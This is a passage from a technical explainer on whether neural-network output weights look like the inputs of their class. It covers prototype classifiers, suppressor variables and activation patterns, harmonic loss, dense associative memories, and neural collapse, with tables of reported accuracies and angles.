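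On MNIST, dropping them makes the results much worse. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a network with no hidden layer and six output neurons per digit, so that each digit could have several typical shapes.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Appearance of the weights or centres |
|---|---|---|
| Trained inner-product network | 96.51% | Unlike digits |
| Fitted centres without the constants d_k | 89.12% | Slightly more like digits |
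| The same centres after further training | 96.70% | Much less like digits than before |

Removing the trained biases tripled the error rate, which means they had been correcting for misplaced centres. Further training recovered the accuracy by moving the centres away from the digits rather than by restoring the biases. The fitted centres also remained far from those of k-means, a clustering method that places each centre at the mean of a group of pictures. All these comparisons were made by eye, without average distances.

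Classifying inputs by their nearest centre evidently does not guarantee that the centres are close to the inputs of their class. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues saw the same in learning vector quantization (LVQ), an older family of methods that classify by the nearest prototype. The simplest version learned prototypes that were recognisable as digits, and its accuracy was 90.78%. A later version, LVQ2.1, reached 94.04%, but its prototypes no longer represented their digits and had some negative pixels.

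Deep networks seem to depend less on their biases. Méndez and colleagues took five networks pretrained on a large photograph collection and replaced the logits with the cosine between w_k and the features, which discards the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors. Accuracy on 1,000 classes fell by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point, for example from 83.29% to 82.67% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. This shows that the directions of the weight vectors carry nearly all the information needed to classify. Méndez and colleagues also take it as evidence that the weight vectors are prototypes, but a cosine classifier can succeed even if the angle between w_k and the features of its class is large, as long as the other weight vectors are at larger angles.

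### Euclidean distance, cosine and structural similarity

The cosine does not depend on the length of w_k, so scaling the weights leaves it unchanged, but adding an offset can change it. Structural similarity, a measure for comparing images, combines the differences in average brightness and contrast with the correlation between pixels, normally within small windows that slide across the image. It equals 1 for identical images. It takes brightness values as input, so one first has to rescale a weight image to the range from 0 to 1, which removes the overall scale and the information about which weights were negative.

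The next table shows all three measures for the three-pixel example. Structural similarity is computed with the whole picture as one window and without the small constants that normally prevent division by zero. Each cell gives the value for class A, then the value for class B. All four versions classify both pictures correctly if w_B is treated the same way.

| Version of w_A | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Structural similarity |
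|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, −1), as trained | 1.41 / 2.45 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.82 / −0.82 |
| (0, 10, −10), multiplied by 10 | 13.5 / 14.9 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.82 / −0.82 |
| (10, 1, −1), common vector added | 9.06 / 9.27 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| (1, 1, 0), fitted centre | 0 / 1.41 | 1 / 0.50 | 1 / −0.50 |

The common vector raises the cosine with the correct class from 0.50 to 0.77, but this is not an improvement because it raises the cosine with the wrong class far more. Subtracting the average weight vector from the weights and the global mean from the inputs removes the problem, and the centred cosine in the example is exactly 1. Without this centring, a cosine is hard to interpret, particularly for MNIST, where all pictures share a black background and many share ink in the middle.

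Averaging the inputs also affects the angle to w_k. If all inputs have length 1, the average cosine between w_k and the inputs equals cos(w_k, μ_k) multiplied by the length of μ_k, which is below 1 whenever the inputs differ. The angle to the class mean is therefore smaller than the angle to a typical input, as is the squared distance. Studies that report the angle to the class mean will show closer agreement than studies that report the angle to typical inputs.

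In a deep network, even the cosine depends on the scale of each hidden neuron, which is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves all logits unchanged, but one entry of the features grows and the matching entry of w_k shrinks. If w_k and the class mean were both (1, 1), with a cosine of 1, they would become (0.1, 1) and (10, 1), with a cosine of 0.20. Weight decay removes much of this freedom because it penalises both sets of weights and so favours a particular balance between them.

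### Measured values

The published averages are for features rather than pixels, and most are angles. *Boosting Network Weight Separability via Feed-Backward Reconstruction* reports two measures for each of three CIFAR10 classes in a ResNet, with and without an extra loss that rewards output weights from which the features can be rebuilt. For the class "deer", the Euclidean distance between the weights and the mean features is 0.666 without the loss and 0.616 with it. The "cosine similarity" is 0.223 without the loss and 0.190 with it.

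The second pair of figures is almost certainly values of 1 − cos θ for normalised vectors. They cannot be similarities in the usual sense, because the extra loss would then have increased the angle between the vectors while reducing their distance, and the paper counts lower values as better in both cases. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ), and half the squares of 0.666 and 0.616 are 0.222 and 0.190. The actual similarities are then about 0.78 and 0.81, or angles of 39° and 36°.

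Two other studies report the angle between each output weight vector and the mean features of its class, averaged over all classes. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trained a ResNet-50 on half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, with each person as a class. Its loss, also called ArcFace, normalises features and weights to the same length and requires each feature vector to be closer in angle, by a margin, to the weight vector of its class than to any other. *Angular Learning* (Wu and Wang, 2019) compared ArcFace with ordinary softmax training on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. It also tested centre loss, which adds a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and a stored centre for its class.

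| Network and data | Training loss | Mean angle from w_k to its class mean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces (Deng and colleagues) | Softmax with normalised vectors | 44.3° |
| | ArcFace | 14.3° |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 (Wu and Wang) | Softmax | 52.1° |
| | Centre loss | 32.1° |
| | ArcFace | 0.1° |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR100 (Wu and Wang) | Softmax | 23.2° |
| | Centre loss | 19.9° |
| | ArcFace | 0.6° |

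These angles can be compared with a baseline of about 90°, the angle Deng and colleagues found between weights and features before training. Ordinary training therefore brings the weights much closer to their classes but still leaves a considerable gap. On CIFAR10 the gap was 52°, even though the network classified over 99.9% of its training pictures correctly.

The offset problem may also explain part of that gap. In the CIFAR10 network, the softmax weight vectors were on average 73° apart. Ten vectors of equal length that add up to zero would be about 96° apart on average, so the smaller angle implies that a shared component makes up over a third of their squared length. In the CIFAR100 network, the weight vectors were almost exactly 90° apart, the shared component was negligible, and the angle to the class means was less than half as large as in the CIFAR10 network. Wu and Wang trained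 with Adam, which, unlike plain gradient descent, can change the shared component.

A small angle between a weight vector and its own class can also be misleading without the angles to other classes. Deng and colleagues tried a loss that penalises the angle between each feature vector and the weight vector of its class. It reduced the mean angle between weight vectors and class means to 8.8°, lower than with ArcFace. But each weight vector was only 31° from its nearest neighbour, compared with 70° for normalised softmax, and the network was worse than ArcFace at telling whether two photographs showed the same person.

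Training with softmax loss does little to close the remaining gap. Li and Wang (2019), in *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss*, give an example with two weight vectors of length 1 and a feature vector nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines of 0.05 and −0.05. The first class gets a probability of 0.52 if the feature vector has length 1, and 0.99 if it has length 50. The network can thus raise the probability by lengthening its features, without turning them towards the weights. To counter this, Li and Wang add a multiple of the correct class's weight vector to each of the others when computing the training loss, which forces the features closer to the weight vector of their own class.

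Centre loss closes only part of the gap because it pulls the features towards a stored centre rather than towards the weight vector. *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati, 2025) instead uses the output weight vector itself as the centre, and adds the squared distance between it and the features of its class to the loss. It also resets all these vectors to the same length at the start of each epoch. The term ½‖c_k‖² is then the same for every class, so the class with the largest dot product is also the one with the nearest centre, and no bias is needed. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 95.16% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 78.56% on CIFAR100, compared with 93.81% and 75.12% with cross-entropy alone.

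The same remedy would not work on raw pixels, because a network without hidden layers cannot change the pictures, their class means or the scatter around those means. A deep network can move its features towards the weight vectors and reduce their scatter, which lowers the minimum possible distance.

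## Does a weight image show the class or what separates it from other classes?

When weights act directly on pixels and training uses cross-entropy, a weight image mostly shows what separates its class from the others. Some weights do not show even that, because a pixel can get a large weight for cancelling noise in other pixels. But other losses and architectures produce weight images that look like digits, and those classifiers are about as accurate.

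### Large weights on pixels without class information

Suppose pixel 1 lies on an object, pixel 2 lies on the background beside it, and the lighting varies between photographs. Pixel 1 has the value x₁ = s + d, where s depends on the class and d is the brightness that the lighting adds. Pixel 2 has the value x₂ = d. The difference x₁ − x₂ is s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equally large, although pixel 2 alone carries no information about the class.

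Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example for brain recordings, where d might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. They warn researchers against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a process takes place. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

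A suppressor can even have the largest weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the weights for the general case x₁ = a₁s + d₁d and x₂ = d₂d as 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). If pixel 2 records the lighting at a tenth of the strength that pixel 1 does (a₁ = d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.1), the weights are (1, −10).

The weight can also be positive. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the inputs are negatively correlated within each class. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Input 2 has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but adding it to the classifier raises the correlation between its score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

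A pixel can also differ between the classes and still have zero weight. In the earlier example of Fisher's linear discriminant, two pixels varied together, and only the first was brighter, by 1, in the positive class. If the second were also brighter there, by 0.5, its weight would be zero, because it would add no information about the class beyond what the first provides.

How much a weight image differs from the class depends on the data. If x₂ in the lighting example also had independent noise with the same variance as d, the best weights would be proportional to (1, −0.5). If the noise had nine times the variance of d, they would be proportional to (1, −0.1), and the weight image would nearly match the class.

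### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction. Instead of the weights, which specify how to compute the score from the inputs, they look at how each input varies with the score. They call the result the activation pattern. For a single output it is

a = Σ_x w / Var(z),

where z = w·x is the score and Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs over all classes. Entry j of Σ_x w is the covariance between pixel j and the score.

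In the lighting example, let s and d be uncorrelated with variances σ_s² and σ_d². Pixel 1 then has variance σ_s² + σ_d², pixel 2 has variance σ_d², and their covariance is σ_d². With w = (1, −1),

Σ_x w = (σ_s² + σ_d² − σ_d², σ_d² − σ_d²) = (σ_s², 0).

The score equals s, so its variance is σ_s² and the pattern is (1, 0), with zero for the pixel that has no class information. On MNIST the formula would also remove the speckle at the edge of a weight image, because a pixel that is black in every picture has zero covariance with the score.

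For several outputs, the formula becomes A = Σ_x W Σ_z⁻¹, where the columns of W are the weight vectors and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the scores. The inverse exists only if the scores are linearly independent. They are not independent in a softmax classifier trained from zero with plain gradient descent, because the weight vectors add up to zero and so each score is minus the sum of the others, apart from the biases. One can still apply the single-output formula to each class separately.

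In the derivation, the inputs are x = az + ε, and the remainder ε is assumed to be uncorrelated with the score. Haufe and colleagues prove that for any linear model, exactly one pattern a satisfies this assumption. The score must also isolate the signal well, which is harder to achieve. If training had stopped at w = (1, −0.5), the score would still contain half the lighting, and with equal variances the pattern would be proportional to (1, ⅓).

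A test of the method used artificial recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of sensors. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% a distracting source and 30% noise. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After the transformation, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every case.

The activation pattern is only weak evidence of what a classifier has learned, though. If the classifier minimises squared error, the pattern Σ_x w is the covariance between each pixel and the class label, as Haufe and colleagues point out. For class k, this is proportional to the class mean minus the global mean, which anyone can compute without training a classifier. The equivalence is only approximate for cross-entropy, but a pattern that looks like a 3 is still mainly evidence about pictures of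 3s rather than about how the network recognises them.

Later work has mostly defended the distinction between weights and patterns and extended it to other methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that, for a two-input classifier, the activation pattern gives the suppressor no importance, while two common tests that alter an input and measure the effect on the classifier give it some. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats giving importance to a suppressor as a fault in such methods, because changing a suppressor has no effect on the target in the real world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view and examines the problem in non-linear models.

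Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to explain. *Scrutinizing XAI* describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A classifier diagnoses the disease better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, even though sex has nothing to do with the disease. An explanation of the classifier should therefore include sex, but an explanation of the disease should not. Similarly, a weight image correctly shows what a one-layer network computes but is a poor picture of the class.

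*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of its patterns, on the grounds that class labels, penalties on the weights and correlated sources can all influence the sign. For digits, taking absolute values would discard the difference between pixels with more ink than average and pixels with less.

### A positive and a negative prototype for each neuron

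Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues tried to get prototypes out of training itself. Training adds some inputs to a weight vector and subtracts others, so they gave each output neuron two vectors: a positive prototype c⁺ for the added inputs and a negative prototype c⁻ for the subtracted ones. The neuron's score is

z = −½(‖x − c⁺‖² − ‖x − c⁻‖²),

which is high for inputs that are closer to c⁺ than to c⁻. Expanding the squares cancels ‖x‖² and leaves an ordinary output neuron with weights c⁺ − c⁻ and bias −½(‖c⁺‖² − ‖c⁻‖²). In the three-pixel example, class A could have c⁺ = (1, 1, 0) and c⁻ = (1, 0, 1), the pictures of A and B. Their difference is (0, 1, −1), the weight vector that gradient descent found.

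Their MNIST network has six output neurons per digit. For each training picture x, the algorithm multiplies all 60 scores by a trained constant β and applies softmax, which gives neuron j the probability p_j. It also applies softmax to the correct digit's six neurons alone, which gives each of them a target τ_j. It then makes two kinds of update:

- for neurons of the correct digit, c⁺ moves by ηβ(τ_j − p_j)(x − c⁺);
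- for all other neurons, c⁻ moves by ηβp_j(x − c⁻).

Both updates move a prototype towards the picture. Full gradient descent would also push the correct digit's negative prototypes and the other digits' positive prototypes away from the picture. The algorithm omits these pushes, which keeps the prototypes close to the data.

The network classified 96.95% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.51% for the ordinary network with the same number of neurons. The positive prototypes looked like their digits, as intended. Unexpectedly, so did the negative ones, although they receive updates only from pictures of other digits. For example, a "3" neuron's negative prototype looked almost exactly like its positive one. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues attribute this to the second update being proportional to p_j, which means that an 8 or a 5 affects the neuron only to the extent that the network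 mistakes it for a 3. The difference c⁺ − c⁻ looked like an ordinary weight image. On this account, a weight image shows how a digit differs from digits that closely resemble it, and whatever they have in common cancels out.

The starting point may explain part of the similarity. The positive prototypes began as k-means centres, and the negative ones began as copies of them with a little random noise added. The learning rate also halved after every epoch, so all the later epochs together could move a prototype only about as far as the first one did. A negative prototype that received few updates would therefore have stayed close to the centre it was copied from. Another network started from random prototypes and reached 96.81%, and its negative prototypes would be a better test of this explanation.

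The weights and bias of an ordinary trained neuron don't determine the two prototypes either. For any vector v, the pair v + ½w and v − ½w has the difference w, and it gives the right bias if v·w = −b. That is a single equation for 784 pixels, so infinitely many pairs compute the same score. If w is short, both prototypes look like v, whatever v shows. The prototypes therefore look like digits because of the training algorithm, not because of what the neuron computes.

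Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used the positive prototypes to detect inputs that are not digits. They kept the network's predicted class but computed a second probability for it using only the distances to the positive prototypes, and rejected inputs when this probability was low. One test used 400 photographs of faces from the ORL collection, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The other used 100,000 adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered until the network confidently assigned them to a chosen wrong class. Of these, 90,000 started as test digits and 10,000 as random noise.

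| Inputs to reject | Probability used | Digits accepted | Other inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary softmax | 77.95% | 64.50% |
| Faces | From positive prototypes | 96.70% | 98.75% |
| Adversarial images | Ordinary softmax | – | Under 1% |
| Adversarial images | From positive prototypes | 91.34% | 90.39% |

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distance between these inputs and all the positive prototypes. But the second probability is also a softmax, in which ‖x‖² cancels, so it depends only on which prototypes are closer than others. It is low when the positive prototypes indicate a different class from the one the full network chose, or no class in particular. The test detects disagreement between two classifiers. It works well against images designed to fool only one of them, but an attacker who targeted both would probably do better.

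### Harmonic loss

Baek and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their layer computes the distance d_k = ‖x − w_k‖ from the input to each weight vector and turns the distances into probabilities:

p_k = d_k^(−r) / Σ_j d_j^(−r).

The harmonic loss is −log p_c for the correct class c, as in cross-entropy. The user chooses the exponent r, which sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. With two classes and r = 4, an input twice as far from the wrong class's weight vector as from the correct class's gets a probability of 0.94 for the correct class, whatever the distances are.

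If each class had only one picture, the loss would reach zero at w_c = x, where d_c = 0. The weights therefore don't have to keep growing to lower the loss, whereas with cross-entropy they do. Baek and colleagues confirm this with two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in separate classes. With harmonic loss, the length of the weights levels off.

They also claim that the harmonic layer separates classes better, which is less convincing. In their second example, four points surround a fifth at (0, 0), each in its own class, and only the harmonic layer learns to classify the middle one. Their formula for the ordinary layer has no biases, so all the layer's logits are 0 at (0, 0). With biases, an ordinary layer can reproduce any nearest-point classifier, so it could separate all five points.

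A real class contains many different pictures, so no w_k can equal all of them. The optimum is still finite because the probabilities depend on ratios of distances. If all the weight vectors moved very far away, these ratios would be nearly the same for every picture, and the network could no longer separate the classes. A softmax over squared distances depends instead on their differences, which keep growing as the centres move apart. This probably explains why the earlier distance network by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, which used such a softmax, learned centres that don't look like digits.

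For picture i, one step of gradient descent on the harmonic loss moves w_k by

ηr(y_ik − p_ik)(x_i − w_k) / d_ik².

Pictures of class k attract w_k and other pictures repel it, so the loss still subtracts. At an optimum the steps cancel, which gives

w_k = Σ a_i x_i / Σ a_i, with a_i = (y_ik − p_ik)/d_ik².

Here w_k is a weighted average of training pictures, with negative coefficients for pictures of other classes. Dividing by Σ a_i fixes its scale and makes every pixel that is always black exactly zero. We don't need to rescale it with α and u before measuring distances to the class.

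Baek and colleagues trained a 784 × 10 layer on MNIST with each loss for ten epochs. Test accuracy was 92.50% with cross-entropy and 92.49% with harmonic loss. The harmonic weight images looked like the ten digits, with weights of almost exactly zero at most of the edge pixels. The cross-entropy images did not look like digits and had non-zero weights around the edge.

Baek and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and did not report how far the weights are from the class means. The harmonic layer assigns each MNIST digit to its nearest weight vector. If those vectors were exactly the class means, it would get only about 82% of digits right. It gets ten percentage points more, so the gain must come from differences between its weights and the means.

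The comparison shows that accuracy does not determine what a weight image looks like. Neither does the network's architecture, because an ordinary layer with the harmonic weights and biases of −½‖w_k‖² would make the same decisions as the harmonic layer. An ordinary one-layer network can therefore have weights that look like digits, but training it with cross-entropy does not produce them.

A follow-up supports harmonic loss more generally but does not settle this point. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of vision network on five image collections, including MNIST, with several distance measures. Cosine distance gave the most reliable accuracy, although cross-entropy remained a strong competitor on the hardest collection. They measured interpretability by how few directions account for most of the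 variation in the features, which does not show whether w_k looks like its class. They also narrow the original claim that the loss does not depend on scale. The claim holds only when inputs and weights grow by the same factor, so lengthening the weights while the pictures stay fixed changes the probabilities.

### From features to prototypes in associative memories

Architecture can have the same effect as the loss. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, studied networks that store a set of vectors, called memories, and complete a partial input by finding memories that match it. For MNIST, each of 2,000 memories had 784 entries for the pixels and ten for the classes. The network received a digit's pixels and filled in the class. Its energy, the quantity that it lowers when it fills in missing entries, is

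E = −Σ F(ξ·σ), with F(u) = uⁿ for positive u and 0 otherwise,

where σ is the current state of all the pixels and class entries and the sum runs over all memories ξ.

Krotov and Hopfield show that one update of the class entries is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer. The pixel part of each memory is the weight vector of a hidden neuron, and the class part contains that neuron's outgoing weights. The activation function is the derivative of F, which for n = 2 is ReLU up to a constant factor. The memories can be displayed as weight images because they act directly on pixels, but each belongs to a hidden neuron, and one digit can have many memories.

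With n = 2 or 3, the memories did not look like digits, and most voted for three to five classes at once. With n = 20, many were recognisable digits. With n = 30, most showed a whole digit or a large part of one, and over 40% voted for a single class.

The power n controls how many memories contribute substantially to each classification. If one memory matches the input 10% better than another, its activation is 1.1 times as large with n = 2, but about 16 times (1.1²⁹) as large with n = 30. A memory that almost determines the class alone has to contain most of the information about the digit, but when several memories contribute, each can hold a fragment. For more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test digits in the n = 30 network, no other memory came within 10% of the largest contribution.

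Accuracy changed much less than the images did. The error rate was about 1.6% with n = 2 and slightly lower with n = 3, and Krotov and Hopfield describe performance as still competitive around n = 20. The networks also differed in their training loss, which raised each output's error to a power of 4 to 8 for small n and about 60 for n = 20 and 30. The higher power puts far more emphasis on the largest errors, which may explain some of the change in the memories.

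*Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (Thériault and Tantari, 2025) reports recognisable digits with only 25 memories. Every picture and every memory is scaled to length 1. The loss rewards a high joint probability of the picture and its label, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the label given the picture. The memories therefore have to capture what digits look like. In the gradient of this loss, every picture has a positive or zero coefficient for every memory, so training never subtracts one digit from the weights of another.

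## In a deep network, how closely do output weights match the features of their class?

Late in training, the output weights for each class in a deep network can point in almost exactly the same direction as the class's average features minus the global mean. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that features and weights approach the same highly symmetric arrangement, a process they named neural collapse.

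### Four properties

Suppose there are K classes with equally many training pictures. Let h_i be the feature vector of picture i, μ_k the mean feature vector of class k, μ the global mean, and m_k = μ_k − μ the centred class mean. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

1. The features of each class gather at their mean. For every training picture i of class k, h_i → μ_k, so the within-class scatter S_k goes to zero.
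2. The centred class means become equally long and equally spaced. For any two classes j and k, cos(m_j, m_k) → −1/(K − 1).
3. The output weights align with the centred class means, w_k → αm_k, with the same positive number α for every class. This is called self-duality.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean, so the class with the largest w_k·h + b_k is also the one with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

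The cosine in the second property follows from centring. The vectors m_k add up to zero, so the dot product of m_1 with their sum is zero. If they all have length r and every pair has the same cosine c, then r² + (K − 1)r²c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1). No set of K vectors can have a larger angle between every pair.

### Three classes in a plane

With three classes the cosine is −½ and the angle 120°. The centred means then lie in a plane and, if they have length 1, can be written as

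m_1 = (1, 0), m_2 = (−½, √3/2), m_3 = (−½, −√3/2).

If w_k = αm_k and the biases cancel the contribution of the global mean, a picture of class 1 has logits α, −α/2 and −α/2, so the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 1.5α.

Correct classification doesn't require this alignment. Suppose we rotate all three weight vectors by 50° but not the features. The logits for a class 1 input become 0.64α, −0.98α and 0.34α, so it is still classified correctly, and by symmetry so are inputs from the other two classes. But the gap between the top two logits shrinks from 1.5α to 0.30α. To restore it, the weights would have to be five times as long, which would make a penalty on their squared length 25 times as large. Weight decay therefore favours alignment even when accuracy is already perfect.

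ReLU features are never negative, so they can be at most 90° apart, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are. Subtracting the global mean (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) turns the first into (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and the centred vectors are 120° apart, as required. A perfectly self-dual w_1 is proportional to (2, −1, −1), which makes an angle of 35° with the uncentred class mean (1, 0, 0). With K such classes the cosine of this angle is √((K − 1)/K), so the angle is 18° for ten classes and 6° for 100. Part of the angle that Wu and Wang measured between weights and uncentred class means would therefore remain even under complete collapse, but the 52° they found on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, is much larger than 18°.

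### Measuring self-duality

Let W be the matrix with columns w_1, …, w_K and M the matrix with columns m_1, …, m_K. The distance from self-duality is

d = ‖ W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the norms removes the overall scale, but only one scale for all classes together. If one weight vector is too long relative to the others, d is above zero even when every w_k points in the right direction.

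The distance d is 0 for perfect self-duality and √2 ≈ 1.41 for unrelated matrices. If W and M are each written out as one long vector, the angle θ between them satisfies d² = 2(1 − cos θ). In the three-class example, the 50° rotation gives d = 0.85.

Papyan and colleagues tested three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and, for each of the 21 combinations of network type and collection, examined the one with the lowest final test error. All classes had the same number of pictures. Training lasted 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the others, well past the point where the networks classified practically every training picture correctly. As training went on, d² fell and the within-class scatter kept shrinking relative to the distances between class means.

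Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases between the first epoch with practically no training errors and the last epoch. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three cases, most for a DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.04% to 62.38%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of collapse on accuracy from the other effects of training longer.

### Why weights and features align

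The third property follows from the first two and the way training builds output weights. With weight decay λ, training comes to rest where w_k is the sum of all n feature vectors multiplied by (y_ik − p_ik)/(λn), as Yeh and colleagues proved. Suppose that the features have gathered at equally spaced means and that each picture gives every wrong class the same small probability q. The features of class k then have the coefficient (K − 1)q and all others have −q. Adding them up gives

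w_k = (q/λ)(μ_k − μ).

In a collapsed network, w_k points in the direction of the class mean minus the global mean μ, which is also the direction of the first training step from zero weights. With further training on raw pixels, the weights turn away from this direction to cancel variation within the classes. The features of a collapsed network have no such variation, so none of them gets a large weight for acting as a suppressor. Because w_k is a difference, μ must be added back to get the class mean.

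Papyan and colleagues prove the same implication in two settings with fixed features, one using squared error and one using the maximum-margin solution that Soudry and colleagues derived for cross-entropy. Both proofs assume that the features have collapsed. To explain why they collapse, theorists often use a simplified model in which training can choose every feature vector freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any output for any picture. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) used an early version of this model and showed that its best solutions are exactly the collapsed ones.

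Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, brought the model closer to practice. They minimise the average cross-entropy plus

(λ_W/2) Σ ‖w_k‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ ‖h_i‖²

and a similar penalty on the biases. If there are at least as many features as classes and each class has N pictures, every optimal solution satisfies

h_i = √(λ_W/(λ_H N)) w_k for every picture i of class k.

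The right-hand side doesn't depend on the individual picture, so all features of a class coincide, and they are parallel to the weights. For a single feature vector h and weight vector w at an angle θ, the logit is ‖w‖‖h‖ cos θ, and the penalties depend only on the two lengths. Turning the vectors towards each other raises the logit without increasing the penalties, so the best angle is zero.

Real training does not penalise the features directly. Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay on the earlier layers does so indirectly, because small weights and bounded inputs can produce only features of limited length. They proved that, with more features than classes, the only local minima of the simplified loss are the best solutions, and concluded that the choice of optimiser matters little. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 showed neural collapse on MNIST and CIFAR10 with each of three optimisers.

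### Shallow networks on actual input data

Free features leave out the pictures entirely. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, put them back for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. They proved that training leads to a form of collapse without any weight decay, under these main conditions:

- the dot product of two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't;
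- the initial weights are very small, and each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length;
- training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

With more than two classes, each hidden neuron must also favour one class from the start, and the inputs must satisfy a stricter separation condition. Min and colleagues think the stricter condition is unnecessary in practice.

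Early in training, each surviving hidden neuron turns towards the average input of one class and becomes inactive for the others. From then on the network effectively trains a separate linear network for each class. The features end up with the directions

h_i ∝ s_k (u_k·x_i) φ_k for every input i of class k,

where φ_k is a unit vector and s_k a positive constant. The vector u_k is the direction in input space that gives the largest possible minimum dot product with the inputs of the class. It is a combination of inputs of class k alone, with no others subtracted.

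The features of a class therefore collapse to a line rather than a point. If u_k·x_i is 2 for one picture and 3 for another, the second feature vector is 1.5 times as long as the first but has the same direction. The directions φ_k of different classes are perpendicular, and the output weights satisfy

w_k ∝ s_kφ_k − (1/K) Σ_j s_jφ_j.

So self-duality holds after subtracting an average over the classes, as in the ReLU example above. It is exact only if the constants s_k are equal.

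Raw MNIST images violate the first condition because their pixels are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. After subtracting the average digit, images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 approximately satisfy it. Min and colleagues trained a network on these three digits and approximated the pixels and the features using only three directions each. The relative error was about 61% for the pixels but only 0.2% for the features.

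### Where alignment is incomplete

In practice, alignment depends on the optimiser. For *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks for 200 epochs each on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The decisive factor was how the optimiser applies weight decay. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before dividing each entry by its recent size. AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate step. SGDW does the same for SGD, which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches. The table gives the distance d and the angle, first with the same settings for all optimisers and then for the best run of each.

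| Optimiser | Same settings | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.35 (20°) | 0.13 (7°) |
| SGDW | 0.80 (47°) | 0.10 (6°) |
| Adam | 0.29 (17°) | 0.17 (10°) |
| AdamW | 0.78 (46°) | 0.49 (28°) |

The best AdamW run had well-collapsed features and nearly equally spaced class means, so the failure was in the weights. Their sum across classes had grown instead of going to zero. Plain gradient descent without weight decay leaves this sum unchanged, but a simplified optimiser that changes every weight by the same amount does not. If a feature is high for one class out of ten, this optimiser raises that class's weight by one unit and lowers each of the other nine by one unit, so the sum falls by eight. Zhao and colleagues proved that, with features fixed in a collapsed arrangement, separate weight decay limits the resulting component shared by all classes' weights but never removes it. Centred class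 means always sum to zero, so a shared component in the weights increases d.

The shared component doesn't affect classification, which may be why accuracy hardly depended on alignment. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam with the same total weight decay, alignment improved steadily but validation accuracy barely changed. The fourth property doesn't indicate alignment either, because it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other properties did.

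Ordinary cross-entropy training can also leave output weights far from matching the features of their class on standard image datasets. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared it in *Neural Collapse by Design* with an existing loss, NormFace, and two of their own, NTCE and NONL. All three scale features and weights to length 1, so that only their directions matter. They trained ResNet-18s and reported a squared distance between features and weights.

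| Loss | Squared distance, CIFAR10 / CIFAR100 | Accuracy, CIFAR10 / CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.59 / 0.83 | 94.6% / 72.1% |
| NormFace | 0.12 / 0.01 | 94.8% / 72.4% |
| NTCE | 0.08 / 0.01 | 94.7% / 72.9% |
| NONL | 0.11 / 0.01 | 94.9% / 73.6% |

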